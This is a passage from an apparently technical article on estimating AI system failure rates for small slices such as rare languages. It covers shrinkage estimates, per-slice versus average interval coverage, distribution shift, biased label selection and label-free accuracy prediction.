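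The decline can also be abrupt. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models on sequences of languages. Gemini 3 Flash, Google's best-scoring model in that test, averaged a judge score of 93.0 for high-resource languages, 91.6 for medium-resource ones and 79.4 for low-resource ones. An evaluator who had data only for the high and medium groups and extended the trend in a straight line would predict about 90 for the low group. A regression on training-data share has the same weakness when nearly all its precise data come from well-resourced languages.

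These gaps are narrowing. *M-GATE* (2026) found that average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages across successive model releases, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on the low-resource languages. Borrowing from older models through a regression may therefore overstate how badly a new model does in Welsh.

### Predicting a language with no labels

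Researchers can test how well results in some languages predict results in another by hiding one language's results, fitting a model to the rest and predicting the hidden results. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021) found that this kind of prediction worked well for filling gaps in the results for languages already in the data, but concluded that it might need improvement for new languages.

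*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school math problems in 15 languages. The underlying calculations are the same in every language, so differences in scores don't come from some languages having harder questions. The paper predicted scores in each language from the number of web pages in that language, its grammatical distance from English and how efficiently each model splits text in that language into units. It also used each model's size and whether the model reasons step by step before answering.

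| Average error for the hidden language (percentage points) | Average over all models | One particular model |
|---|---|---|
| No data from the language | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Data from ten question templates | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Without any data from the language, the errors were 63% and 39% lower than those of a simple average. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, a direct estimate from 30 to 45 labels would have an error of about 6 points. An estimate this accurate is very useful to an evaluator who has no labels, but much less useful to one who needs to know whether an assistant fails 3% or 8% of the time.

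The ten templates provide more data than ten labels would, because each template is a problem whose names and numbers can be changed. The researchers generated 20 versions of each, for 200 questions in total.

Predicting the average difficulty of a language was easier than predicting which models would do badly in it. The language features explained 92% of the variance between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. One of the largest errors was for English, where Apertus-70B was predicted to score 75% but scored 23%. Several large models also did much worse in Estonian than predicted. Evaluators usually want to know about one particular system, whose performance is harder to predict than the average.

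Hiding one language at a time is also a fairly easy test, because when Estonian is hidden, for example, the predictor can still learn from Icelandic and Marathi. An evaluator may have labels only in major languages. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (2022) describes a test for that situation, which fits the predictor only to languages in the top two resource tiers and then predicts the results for all the others. A method with a small error when one language is hidden could still fail this test. Kawano and colleagues say it is still an open question when estimates for slices without labels are reliable.

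### Testing one system

An evaluator can test whether a system's rare slices follow the pattern of its common ones by labeling more cases from some of the rare slices. For example, if an assistant handles 60 rare languages, the evaluator could pick ten at random and label 100 random conversations from each. Choosing the languages that are easiest to find graders for would bias the test, because those languages probably also have more training text.

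Before looking at the new labels, the evaluator predicts the failure rate in each of the ten languages, using data from the common languages and the regression planned for the final estimates. The most informative result is the average signed difference between the observed and predicted rates. If the true rates are near 15% and vary around the predictions by 3 points, this average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The test would easily detect the 7-point shortfall in the earlier example and would have about an even chance of detecting a 3-point one.

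The same 1,000 labels give a much rougher estimate of how much failure rates differ among rare languages. With 100 labels in each of ten languages, sampling error alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, the observed figure would rise only to 4.7, which is hard to distinguish from 3.6 with ten languages. An evaluator who mainly wants to measure this variation would do better to cover more languages, even with fewer labels in each.

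Translating the same questions into every language, as Enevoldsen and colleagues and da Silva and Eicher did, shows whether the system handles identical requests worse in Welsh. But Welsh speakers may ask about different things, so an evaluator who wants the failure rate in actual use needs real Welsh conversations.

Choosing the ten languages at random also makes them exchangeable with the other 50 rare languages, so the evaluator doesn't have to argue that they are. If the predictions were 7 points too low on average for the ten, they are probably too low by a similar amount on average for the rest. This reasoning doesn't cover languages missing from the original list of 60, and Welsh in particular could still be an exception.

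## Whether accuracy on average is enough for any single slice

Suppose Welsh does turn out to be an exception, and an assistant fails 15% of the time in Welsh but close to 5% of the time in 49 other languages. The evaluator has 20 labels from each language. If the failure rates in the other languages have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, the standard deviation across all 50 is still 2 points, as in the earlier example. Shrinkage makes the Welsh estimate slightly worse, raising its average squared error from 64 to 75 (in squared percentage points). It lowers the squared error for each of the other languages by about 20, or roughly 1,000 in total. A method that minimizes total error will always make one estimate worse if that improves the others by more in total.

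### Coverage across slices and coverage in one slice

A 95% interval from a hierarchical model should contain the true rate for 95% of slices on average, but its coverage for any one slice depends on how far that slice's true rate is from the rate the model predicts.

In the Welsh example, the interval is the shrunken estimate plus or minus 3.6 points. After three failures in 20 labels, it runs from 2.8% to 10.1%. It reaches the true rate of 15% only after ten or more failures, which happens in about one in 4,000 samples. The beta-binomial model does a little better because its intervals widen as failures accumulate, but they still reach 15% only after eight or more failures, which happens in about one in 170 samples. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval after three failures is much wider, from 3.2% to 37.9%, and such intervals contain the true rate in 98% of samples.

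The table shows what happens at other true rates when the model predicts 5%:

| True failure rate | Coverage, hierarchical interval | Coverage, exact interval | Typical error, shrunken estimate (points) | Typical error, direct estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 99% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 5% | almost 100% | 98% | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 8% | 81% | 98% | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 32% | 99% | 4.4 | 6.7 |
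| 12% | 3% | 99% | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| 15% | 0.02% | 98% | 8.6 | 8.0 |

The shrunken estimate's interval becomes unreliable well before the estimate itself becomes less accurate than the direct one. At a true rate of 12%, the shrunken estimate is still more accurate, but its interval almost never contains the true rate. An evaluator could therefore be right to prefer the shrunken estimate and still badly misjudge its uncertainty.

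The Welsh interval almost always misses the true rate, but this doesn't show up in the average. Across the 50 languages, the hierarchical intervals contain the true rate about 97% of the time, which is above their nominal level.

These Welsh figures assume a failure rate that is nearly impossible under the model. If failure rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance that a language has a rate of 15% or more is about 1 in 3.5 million. In that case, 95% is the right level of confidence for a language the evaluator knows nothing special about. But the evaluator can't confirm from 50 languages with 20 labels each that the bell curve holds so far from the average.

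The misses also don't even out over time. If the company tests 40 successive versions of the assistant and the Welsh failure rate stays at 15%, there is a 99% chance that all 40 Welsh intervals will miss it. If rare languages are the ones where the assistant fails more often than predicted, the figures for their speakers will be misleading every time.

A better prediction helps more than a small change in the weights. In the earlier version of the example that used training data to predict a 12% failure rate for Welsh, the interval after three failures just reaches 15%. If the true rate is 15%, intervals calculated this way contain it about 60% of the time.

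### Making the average hold

Even average coverage can fail if the slices don't follow a bell curve. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that the average coverage of a standard 95% empirical Bayes interval can drop to 74%. The risk grows as the shrinkage weight γ falls. The paper suggests a rule of thumb that average coverage will be less than 5 points below the stated level if γ is at least 0.3. With 20 labels, Welsh has a weight of 0.144, and it would need about 51 labels to reach 0.3.

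At a weight of 0.144, the formula gives a worst case of about 87%. This occurs when 84% of languages have exactly the predicted rate and the other 16% are about 5 points away from it. An AI system that works equally well in most languages and much worse in a few would look somewhat like this.

Armstrong and colleagues keep the usual shrunken estimate but put a wider interval around it. They estimate the variance and *kurtosis* of the true rates from the data. Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from a few extreme slices. They then find the distribution with that variance and kurtosis for which the interval would miss most often, and widen the interval until it would still contain the true rate 95% of the time on average across slices.

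If the true rates do follow a bell curve, the robust interval is unnecessary, but it is at most 11.4% longer than the standard one when γ is at least 0.1. With smaller weights it can be up to 39% longer. In an application to the effects of US neighborhoods on children's later incomes, the robust intervals were only 12% to 25% as long as those from each neighborhood's own data.

The guarantee holds only with many slices and accurate standard errors. In simulations with 100 units and ten observations from each, the robust intervals' average coverage was at least 92% when the observations followed a bell curve, but fell to 88% in the worst case when they were skewed. The standard empirical Bayes intervals fell to about 79% in both cases. Failure counts from ten labels are often skewed too.

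Fogliato and colleagues used these intervals for language model accuracy by topic, mostly with at least 90% average coverage. They warn that using such intervals to test a claim about a particular topic may lead to unsupported conclusions. They also advise against minimizing the average error across all topics if the evaluator cares about only some of them.

Robust intervals don't solve the problem for Welsh. The simplest version, which uses only the variance across languages, widens the Welsh interval from 3.6 to 6.4 points on either side. The wider interval reaches 15% only when a sample has seven or more failures, which happens in about 2% of samples.

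The intervals can, however, target average coverage within a group of slices. If the evaluator includes a variable in the regression, such as whether a language is rare, the method aims for 95% average coverage among rare languages and among common ones separately. This requires that the spread around the regression be the same in both groups or that the evaluator estimate it separately for each. Even then, the interval for a particular rare language, such as Welsh, could miss the true failure rate.

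### Keeping the guarantee in every slice

Another approach uses data from other slices while maintaining coverage in every slice. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) builds on an idea John Pratt published in 1963.

A standard 95% interval splits its 5% allowance for error equally between samples that come out too low and too high. Yu and Hoff split it unequally, depending on which candidate rate they are testing. If a candidate rate is well above what other slices suggest, they assign nearly the whole 5% to samples that come out too low. Ruling out a high failure rate then takes less evidence when the slice's own labels also look ordinary, but the interval is wider when they look unusual.

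They divide the 5% allowance for each slice using only the other slices' data. The total stays at 5% however it is divided, so a poor division makes the interval longer without reducing its coverage. Emmenegger and colleagues' recalibration method for automated graders follows a similar principle, but its guarantee holds only approximately when there are few labels.

Yu and Hoff tried their method on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties, with between 1 and 116 homes per county. Standard intervals were 30% wider on average than the new ones, and they were wider in 77 of the 82 counties with more than one home. The new intervals were wider in the other five, which had moderate or large samples and radon levels some way from the average.

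Yu and Hoff then treated the observed county figures as the truth and simulated 10,000 new datasets:

| Type of interval | Average width | Coverage in individual counties |
|---|---|---|
| Each county's own data | 2.28 | 95% in every county |
| Hierarchical model | 1.61 | 91% to 98% |
| Yu and Hoff | 1.60 | 95% in every county |

The new intervals were as narrow on average as the hierarchical ones and kept their coverage in every county. But the improvement over standard intervals is usually much smaller. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result of Pratt's that limits it to about 15% if the interval must cover each unit 95% of the time. The limit applies even if the guess about every unit is exactly right, but it assumes that the standard errors are known. In the radon data they had to be estimated, sometimes from only two or three homes, which makes the standard intervals extremely wide and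 leaves more room for improvement.

The method also assumes that measurements within a slice follow a bell curve, which pass-or-fail labels don't. The exact interval gives a rough idea of the possible gain. After three failures in 20, its upper end falls from 37.9% to 34.4% if the evaluator assigns the whole 5% chance of error to the true rate being above that end. Evidence from 49 other languages could justify this choice, but it can't bring the limit anywhere near the hierarchical model's 10.1% without giving up coverage for Welsh.

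Burris and Hoff adapted the approach to small area estimation in 2020, so an agency can use regression predictions to shorten its intervals and still keep 95% coverage in each area, as long as the sampling errors are close to normal.

### When slices look too much alike

Shrunken estimates also understate how much slices differ. In the example, the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the standard deviation of the shrunken estimates is only about 0.8 points. The direct estimates exaggerate the differences, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

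This matters when someone counts how many languages have failure rates above 8%. If the true rates follow a bell-shaped distribution, about three of the 50 languages are above 8%. The direct estimates put about 13 above that level on average, and the shrunken estimates usually put none.

Shrinkage also narrows the estimated gaps between groups. The Welsh failure rate is 10 points above the typical rate, but the shrunken estimate puts the gap at only 1.4 points on average. For the five commercial speech recognition systems discussed earlier, structured regression lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, the highest of the four groups, and raised the estimate for white women, the lowest.

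Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's bias toward smaller disparities could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. They say it is extremely important to examine confidence intervals as well as estimates. This helps if the intervals are wide enough to include the true gap. An interval that holds only on average across slices may be too narrow, and in the Welsh example it would make the reassuring estimate look more certain than it is.

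Statisticians have also designed estimates that preserve the spread, including a method Thomas Louis proposed in 1984. In the simplest case, it replaces the shrinkage weight γ with its square root. For Welsh, the weight rises from 0.144 to 0.38, and three failures in 20 give an estimate of 8.8% instead of 6.4%. The estimates now have the right standard deviation of 2 points, and on average four or five languages have estimates above 8%, which is closer to the true number.

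This also raises the typical error for an individual language from 1.9 points to 2.2, which is worse than the 2.0 points from reporting 5% for every language. Shen and Louis (1998) proposed a compromise for people who want good ranks, a realistic spread and reasonable individual estimates from one set of numbers. Their method estimates the distribution of true rates and the order of the slices separately, then assigns values from that distribution to the slices in that order.

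These methods can give a regulator a better picture of how unequal performance is, but with only 20 labels per language, they can't reliably show which languages have the high failure rates.

### Searching for the worst slice

Evaluators often want to know where a system performs worst. If they pick the group with the highest observed failure rate, they will usually find noise. Suppose a system fails exactly 5% of the time in each of 50 languages. With 20 labels per language, the highest observed rate will be at least 15% in 98% of evaluations, and at least 20% in just over half of them.

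Shrinkage gives a more realistic figure for that language. It changes the ranking only when languages differ in their number of labels or in the rate the model predicts for them, and then it can hide a real problem. Suppose the AI fails on 15% of Welsh inputs and 10% of Polish ones, and there are 20 labels for Welsh and 300 for Polish. The direct estimates rank Welsh above Polish about 70% of the time. The shrunken estimates do so only about 10% of the time, because the model pulls the Welsh estimate most of the way back to 5% and leaves the Polish one at around 8.6%.

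Clinical researchers face the same problem when they look for patients whom a treatment doesn't help. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. The drug worked overall but had no effect in one subgroup, which made up 30% of patients. The table compares separate estimates with two kinds of shrinkage, whose results varied with the strength of the prior:

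| Method | Finds the subgroup the drug doesn't help | Coverage for that subgroup | Coverage for whichever subgroup looks worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 51% | 95% | 81% |
| Shrinkage, one attribute at a time | 63% to 67% | 82% to 93% | 91% to 93% |
| Shrinkage, all attributes together | 65% | 73% to 81% | 89% to 92% |

Shrinkage was better at finding the right subgroup. It also gave a more reliable interval for whichever subgroup looked worst, because the subgroup that looks worst on separate estimates tends to be one whose results were bad partly by chance. On average, separate estimates overstated the chosen subgroup's *hazard ratio* (the rate of bad outcomes on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one) by about a third.

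The ranking of the methods reverses for the subgroup that the drug truly doesn't help. If researchers had named that subgroup in advance, separate estimates would have kept their 95% coverage, while the shrunken intervals covered the true effect as little as 73% of the time. So an evaluator who scans 50 languages for the worst result has good reason to use shrinkage, but an evaluator who planned from the start to report on Welsh has less reason to use it.

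This subgroup had about 300 patients, so the simulation provides little evidence about slices with ten or twenty cases. Shrinkage would probably move the estimate for an equally unusual slice of that size much closer to the average.

In the GALLIUM trial, whether a treatment appeared to help or harm one subgroup depended on the choice between separate and shrunken estimates. The trial compared two treatments in 1,202 people with a type of lymphoma. The new treatment reduced the risk of progression or death overall, with a hazard ratio of 0.66. Among patients with low-risk disease, only 40 such events occurred, and the separate estimate was 1.17 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.19), which would mean harm. Shrinkage gave estimates between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the model and prior, all of which would mean a benefit. The separate interval is compatible with either benefit or harm, so the apparent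 benefit for these patients comes largely from results in other patients.

For an AI system, the evaluator can often settle such a question by collecting more data. The evaluator could use a ranking of the shrunken estimates to shortlist slices, then add any that matter for other reasons, such as Welsh. New labels from those slices then give estimates unaffected by the chance errors that helped put a slice on the list. With 100 new Welsh labels and a true rate of 15%, the direct estimate would have a standard error of 3.6 points, small enough to distinguish 15% from 5% most of the time.

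### Planning a budget and answering to one group

Average accuracy is a sensible goal for someone who is affected by the total error across all slices. Suppose a company assigns staff in each of 50 languages to handle the conversations in which its assistant fails. If each language has 1,000 conversations a month, direct estimates would typically be off by about 49 failures per language, and shrunken ones by about 19. With the shrunken estimates, the company would expect around 64 failures in Welsh and get 150, but its estimates for the other languages would improve by far more in total than the Welsh one worsened.

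Armstrong and colleagues argue that people who use shrunken estimates have already put results for the whole set of groups ahead of results for any one group, so it is natural for their intervals to do the same. They add that average coverage keeps a familiar meaning, since about 95% of many published intervals will contain the true value. Yu and Hoff reply, in effect, that it is unclear how this helps someone who wants to draw a conclusion about one group.

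That objection is strongest when an organization owes something to each group separately. If a hospital tells Hispanic women over 80 that a risk model fails them less than 10% of the time, accurate figures for white men don't make up for a false one for these women. The hospital also can't defend the claim by saying that such patients are usually close to the average, because it checks them separately partly to find out whether they are.

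Exact intervals are consistent with that duty, but with only six patients they can't show that the hospital has met it. A shrunken estimate may still be a good guess, and the hospital can use it to plan staffing or decide which patients to study next. To promise these patients a failure rate below 10%, the hospital would need at least 29 labels from them with no failures, or a reason to believe the promise that doesn't assume they are typical.

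## Whether estimates survive a change between testing and deployment

Suppose the hospital collects 29 labels from Hispanic women over 80 and finds no failures. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate, just under 10%, applies to patients like those 29. If the hospital admits sicker patients next year, or the vendor updates the model, the bound may no longer hold.

### Four kinds of change

What an evaluator can do about a change depends on its kind. The examples below use the customer-support assistant.

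| What changes | Example | What the evaluator needs to correct for it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of slices | A launch in Wales raises Welsh from 0.1% of conversations to 10% | Each slice's new share of traffic |
| The cases within a slice | Welsh users start pasting in long documents | A record of whatever changed, and labels from every kind of case now in use |
| How often the same cases fail | The company updates the model | New labels |
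| How cases reach the grader | Graders mostly see conversations that led to complaints | Each case's chance of selection, or a new random sample |

Researchers use the term *covariate shift* when the mix of cases changes but the system fails as often as before on each kind of case. They use *concept shift* when the system's failure rate on the same cases changes.

It can be hard to tell from the data which kind of change has happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening falls, perhaps because people are listening less or because a database fault has replaced some users' activity with zeros. A common way to estimate the model's current performance is to use older, labeled data and give more weight to users with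 low activity.

Reweighting worked well in simulations where users really had become less active. Its estimates of the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, were off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When a fault had instead set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, reweighting had an error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. Many of the users with false zeros were still active and unlikely to leave, so they didn't resemble the inactive users in the older data.

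Leest and colleagues got better estimates by reweighting the old data and also reproducing the known faults in it. For faults that left data missing, this lowered the average F1 error on the streaming data from 0.099 to 0.068. The method works only if someone has noticed the fault, so an evaluator who sees Welsh traffic double should first check that the language filter still works.

### Reweighting and its cost

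A change in the mix of slices is the easiest to correct, because the evaluator can poststratify with the new traffic shares. If the assistant fails in 15% of Welsh conversations and 5% of all others, the launch in Wales raises the overall failure rate from 5% to 6%, while the Welsh rate stays the same. The launch also makes the overall estimate less certain. With 20 Welsh labels, the Welsh rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which contributes less than 0.01 points to the standard error of the overall rate before the launch and 0.8 points after it.

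The evaluator can also reweight the cases inside a slice. Suppose 10 of 100 labeled Welsh conversations involve long documents, and such documents then grow from 10% of Welsh use to about 53%. To match the new mix, each long one has to count ten times as much as a short one. The cost shows up in the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as precise:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

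(90 × 1 + 10 × 10)² / (90 × 1² + 10 × 10²) = 190² / 1,090 ≈ 33

So the 100 labels count as about 33. If the evaluator had only 20 labels, two of them from long documents, they would count as fewer than 7.

If 3 of the 10 long conversations and 4 of the 90 short ones failed, the raw failure rate is 7% and the reweighted rate is 18%. The ten long conversations account for more than half the weight in the reweighted estimate. Its standard error is 7.7 percentage points, somewhat more than the 6.7 that 33 equally weighted labels would give, because outcomes vary more among long conversations.

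Some analysts cap the weights to reduce this noise. Leest and colleagues capped theirs at 5. In the Welsh example, that cap would raise the effective sample size to 58, but long documents would get 36% of the total weight instead of 53%, and the estimate would fall to 14%.

Reweighting also can't account for cases that the test left out entirely. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) state the condition of *positivity*, which requires that anything that can occur in use had some chance of occurring in the test. If the company adds voice calls in Welsh and nobody has graded a call, reweighting the existing test results can't show how often the AI fails on those calls.

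Even when positivity holds, the recorded attributes may not capture everything that affects performance. Pfohl and colleagues tested this on US census data by reweighting the whole population to match the recorded attributes of each racial or ethnic group. This accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups for a model predicting income, but generally not for a model predicting enrollment in public health insurance. They compared groups rather than time periods, but reweighting old cases to match new ones also assumes that the recorded attributes are sufficient.

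### How far the failure rate can move

An evaluator who can't say what will change between testing and deployment may still be willing to assume a limit on how much will change. The *total variation distance*, δ, measures this change as the largest difference between testing and deployment in how common any set of cases is. If δ is 5%, no set of cases can be more than 5 percentage points more common in deployment than in testing.

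The cases on which the system fails are one such set. Call that set F, and write P for the distribution of test cases and Q for the distribution of deployment cases. The difference in failure rates can't be larger than the largest difference over all sets A:

|Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ max |Q(A) − P(A)| = δ

After 300 labels with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is therefore 1% + δ. If δ is 5%, the bound is 6%, and a million more labels with no failures would lower it only to 5%. The derivation assumes that the system still handles any given case as it did in the test, so the bound doesn't cover a model update.

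The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the system failing on every new case. If the evaluator can justify assuming that at most half of the new cases fail, the bound becomes 1% + δ/2. When the evaluator knows what changed, reweighting is much more informative than the bound. In the example with long documents, δ is 43%, so a raw failure rate of 7% could become 50% in the worst case, while reweighting gives an estimate of 18%.

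Ten or twenty cases can't show how large δ is. Two samples of ten Welsh conversations will almost certainly have no conversation in common, even if nothing has changed, so comparing them directly would put δ at 100%. A small sample can also miss a real change, since a new kind of conversation that makes up 5% of use will be missing from a sample of 20 about 36% of the time.

Comparing recorded attributes between testing and deployment gives only a lower limit on δ. If the share of long documents rises by 4 points, δ is at least 4%, but it could be far larger, because conversations of the same length can differ in topic or dialect. Thousands of unlabeled conversations would make the lower limit more precise but would not provide an upper limit. Any upper limit on δ is therefore a judgment, and the evaluator should show how the bound on the failure rate changes under several values of δ.

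### Labels from an unrepresentative selection

Labels can be unrepresentative even when neither the system nor its use has changed. In the PRISM simulation described earlier, Kawano and colleagues made rejected responses about twice as likely to get a label as chosen ones. Users rated the rejected responses about 28 points lower than the chosen ones, so a simple average of the labels is nearly 4 points too low, and collecting more labels the same way doesn't correct it.

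With random sampling, the typical error for a slice fell from 2.5 points to 1.7 points when the sample grew from a tenth of the ratings to a fifth. If every slice had the same bias of nearly 4 points, 95% intervals would contain the true value about two-thirds of the time with the smaller sample and only about 40% of the time with the larger one. Coverage falls because the larger sample narrows the intervals without reducing the bias.

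The selection doesn't look extreme by other measures. When 5% of the responses had labels, the correlation between having a label and the user's rating was only about 0.03. Kawano and colleagues note that the resulting bias is typical of opt-in online survey panels.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove the bias from unrepresentative labels, because it uses those same labels to measure the grader's average error. The grader's scores barely distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones, so even a full correction based on them would remove less than a fifth of the bias.

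In this simulation an evaluator could fix the bias by weighting, because the selection probabilities are known. Companies rarely know how much likelier a failed conversation is to reach a grader. If it is k times as likely as a successful one, and a share s of the labeled conversations failed, the true rate is

θ = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Suppose 18% of the labeled Welsh conversations failed. The true rate is 10% if k is 2, and 7% if k is 3. But k can be less than 1 when users complain about slow answers and don't notice wrong ones. If k is one-half, the true rate is 31%. Kawano and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the labels alone which assumption about the selection is right.

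More elaborate corrections have the same limit. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) studied surveys in which only some people respond and a language model predicts everyone's answers. Their method combines the predictions with weights for who responded. When response depended only on recorded attributes, the bias stayed below 0.03 on their scale as long as either the weights or the predictions came from a correct model. When response depended on the missing answers themselves, the bias was about 0.23, and at most 0.2% of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

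How patients are selected into the data can also create false differences between groups. Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) to work out when this happens. If selection depends only on a patient's group or recorded attributes, the best possible risk prediction for that patient stays correct, although average performance usually changes. If selection depends on the outcome, the predicted risks are wrong for the full population. If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, the predictions can be wrong by different amounts in different groups.

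For example, hospital data might leave out a larger share of the women who didn't return than of the men. A risk model fitted to those data would overstate women's risk by more than men's, and a test on the same data wouldn't reveal the difference. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that subgroup evaluations may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

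### What a valid interval describes

The intervals for recorded cases that Kawano and colleagues favor stay meaningful under distribution shift because they need no assumptions about the process that produced the cases. Suppose a company grades a random 300 of September's 1,000 Welsh conversations and finds no failures. It can be 95% confident that at most 8 of the 1,000 failed. If the company updates the model in October, the statement about September still holds and would be useful for investigating how the assistant treated people that month. To forecast October's failures from it, the company would need to assume something about the update and about how much Welsh use will change.

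A better argument for this approach is that the company can repeat it. A new random sample each month gives a valid interval for that month, whatever has changed since the last sample. However, this takes 300 Welsh labels a month, and the company learns about failures only after users have experienced them.

### Borrowing from earlier months

An evaluator with only 20 Welsh labels a month will want to use earlier months too. Pooling them all works well if the failure rate is steady. If it might not be, the evaluator can give older labels less weight. The table shows what happens when the rate has been 10% for a long time and then rises to 20%:

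| Treatment of earlier months | Labels they count as, including the current month | Standard error while the rate is steady (points) | Average estimate in the first month at 20% | In the third month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 20 | 6.7 | 20% | 20% |
| Weight halves each month | 60 | 3.9 | 15% | 18.8% |
| Weight falls by a fifth each month | 180 | 2.2 | 12% | 14.9% |
| Last 12 months pooled equally | 240 | 1.9 | 10.8% | 12.5% |

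The methods that look most precise while the failure rate is steady are also the slowest to adjust when it changes. Their standard errors don't reflect this lag, because the calculation assumes that the rate is constant.

*Time-linked small area models* estimate from the data how much to rely on earlier months. Rao and Yu proposed a version in 1994 that extends the Fay–Herriot model. The failure rate for slice i in month t is

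θᵢₜ = xᵢₜ′β + vᵢ + uᵢₜ, where uᵢₜ = ρuᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

As before, xᵢₜ′β is the regression prediction and vᵢ is a lasting difference between the slice and that prediction. The new term uᵢₜ is a temporary departure. Each month it fades at a rate set by ρ, and a new random change εᵢₜ is added. If ρ is close to 1, departures last for many months, so last month's labels help estimate this month's departure. Labels from 50 languages over several years can show how quickly rates usually drift, even if no single language has enough data to show this on its own.

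This helps with gradual drift, but a model update can suddenly change every rate. Data from earlier months are little help in predicting the size of that change unless those months included similar updates.

After an update, an evaluator could assume that Welsh still compares with other languages as it did before, instead of reusing the old Welsh failure rate. Suppose the previous version failed 15% of the time in Welsh and 5% overall, and the new one fails 3% overall. The new Welsh rate would be 13% if the 10-point gap persists, but 9% if the Welsh rate is still three times the overall rate. An estimate from 20 new Welsh labels has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to tell which figure is closer. The multilingual tests discussed earlier suggest that different models do poorly in many of the same languages, but also that the gaps have narrowed with newer releases.

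When the test questions are fixed, the evaluator can reduce grading by running the new version on the 100 Welsh questions already graded and grading only the answers that changed. If 80 answers are the same, 20 new grades are enough to compare the two versions on all 100. This doesn't work for long conversations, in which a different first answer may change everything the user writes afterward.

Monitoring a small slice is slow because, as in testing, there are few labels to work with. Suppose an evaluator investigates whenever at least 4 of a month's 20 labeled Welsh outputs are failures. If the failure rate stays at 5%, this happens in 1.6% of months. If the rate jumps to 15%, it happens in only 35% of months, so the evaluator will take nearly three months on average to notice. Using the same rule for 50 languages would also produce almost one false alarm a month, even if every language's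 failure rate stayed at 5%.

### Predicting accuracy without new labels

Deployed systems produce plenty of unlabeled cases, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy on these cases without labeling them. The simplest is to average the model's confidence in its own answers. If a model is 90% confident on average and its confidence is well calibrated, about 90% of its answers should be right. *Average thresholded confidence* uses labeled test data to find a confidence cutoff where the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of deployment answers above the same cutoff is then the estimate of accuracy in deployment.

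Both methods assume that a given level of confidence means the same thing in deployment as in testing. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that when this assumption fails, average confidence may systematically understate the error rate.

Accuracy is particularly difficult to estimate for rare classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust a classifier's confidence separately for each class it predicts. Across three image classification tasks and 197 kinds of shift, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points, and from 4.5 to 2.9 for the best of the methods they adapted. On a test set containing only the two rarest classes, it reduced the error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still too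 large for the estimate to be much use to an evaluator.

Another approach is to plot many models' accuracy on test data against their accuracy on shifted data. The points often lie close to a straight line once both axes are stretched near 0% and 100%. Measuring accuracy on the shifted data requires labels, but Baek and colleagues showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that the line can be estimated without them. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer and found that this agreement followed nearly the same line as accuracy.

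Suppose the line has a slope of 1 on the transformed scale, and two models agree on 90% of test cases and 80% of deployment cases. A model with 95% accuracy in testing should then have about 89% in deployment. Baek and colleagues tested the method on a wide range of networks and shifts but didn't claim it works everywhere.

The method requires models that make different mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended it to large pretrained models, whose fine-tuned versions tend to make the same mistakes and therefore agree too often. Starting each version's final layer from different random values fixed this in most tests, while shuffling the training data didn't. On a reading test with Reddit text, the typical relative error was 3.5% with random final layers and 9.6% with shuffled data. Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line on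 Camelyon17, a set of medical images from different hospitals. An evaluator can recognize such cases because the agreement points don't form a line.

There may be no such warning for some slices. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship between accuracies on different subpopulations can be curved. When models rely on a *spurious correlation*, a shortcut that works for most cases but not for the slice in question, the agreement method would systematically overestimate their accuracy on that slice. Such a shortcut is likely to fail on a rare slice.

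Recent results are mixed. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, found that agreement ranked models almost perfectly on two shifted image datasets, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, even though the models' confidence was badly calibrated. But even an accurate ranking doesn't show how often a model fails. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) compares a model's predictions with those of a broadly trained foundation model, after adjusting both to a common scale. This method generally beat earlier ones under distribution shift, but the paper warns that agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong.

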